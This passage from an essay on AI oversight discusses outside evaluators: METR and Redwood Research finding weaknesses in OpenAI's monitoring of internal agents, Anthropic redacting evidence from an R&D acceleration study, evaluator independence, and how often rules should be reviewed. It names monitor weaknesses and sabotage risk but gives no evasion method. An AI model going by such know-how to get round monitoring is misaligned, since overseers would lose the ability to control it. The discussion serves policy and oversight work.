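In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, according to an account by Bot Mutiny, linked in its *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

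METR's next study of Anthropic was more ambitious and showed the limits of this approach. METR's staff spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that the models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

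That is a reasonable concern, and METR doesn't object to every redaction. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. But readers of the later study can't check its central conclusion. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did this before METR had reached any conclusion. This resembles agenda blocking on a small scale, because the company under examination removed a question the examiner had planned to answer.

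Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges such ties. It took no payment for the eleven-week study but used free computing credits from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, so METR had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. METR also says that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

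Gyges is right that METR lacks a government supervisor's authority, since Anthropic can end their arrangement and a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But the argument goes too far if it means that METR has no effect, given the fourth incident and the errors METR found in the February report. A law could fix much of the problem by giving evaluators a right of access and letting officials read the unredacted evidence in confidence. Developers could then keep commercial secrets from one another while the authority that reviews the rules could still see them.

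Even with a legal right of access, evaluators would lack settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature because there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Researchers can't easily improve these methods if the evidence stays secret, which is a good argument for publishing more of it. The lack of settled methods probably doesn't justify delaying evaluators' access.

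This remedy requires a lot of skilled staff time. The eleven-week study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work, to answer one main question about one company. METR raised commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, but that money covers many projects, so the total doesn't show what embedding a team costs. Access also creates a security risk. Attackers stole a key from METR that year and later probed its systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

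Evaluators are also likely to study what they were hired to study. METR's work at Anthropic concerns catastrophic risks, so a union won't learn from it whether AI is eroding its members' skills. Someone outside the company has to be able to add that question to the agenda.

### Would more reviews make the imbalance worse?

Wagner and colleagues suggest that revising rules on request may be cheaper and more reliable than compulsory review. People who have to follow a rule will report its faults without being asked, while an agency that reviewed every rule on a schedule would spend much of its time on rules that work well.

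This argument is strong for errors and needless burdens but much weaker for missing protections, because the people affected may not know that a rule could help them. Agencies could therefore handle faults in existing duties on request and reserve compulsory reviews for questions the regulated companies have little reason to raise. That would cost less than reviewing everything, and it fits the researchers' view of where reviews are most useful.

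Frequent reopening can also favour groups with enough staff to take part every time. Suppose officials reopen a rule ten times in five years, and each review takes three months of an expert's work. A large developer can easily spare the 30 months. A campaign group that can spare only nine will miss seven of the ten reviews, and in those officials may hear only from industry.

Officials could consider most requests together on a fixed date, perhaps every two years, so that smaller groups can prepare. New evidence of serious danger could still reopen a rule sooner. Developers would reasonably object that a useless test also needs quick correction. Officials could suspend such a test until the next review, after which it would resume automatically unless they decided otherwise at the review. They should probably be allowed only one suspension per duty, because repeated suspensions, like those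 of OSHA's formaldehyde rule, can keep a duty from applying for years.
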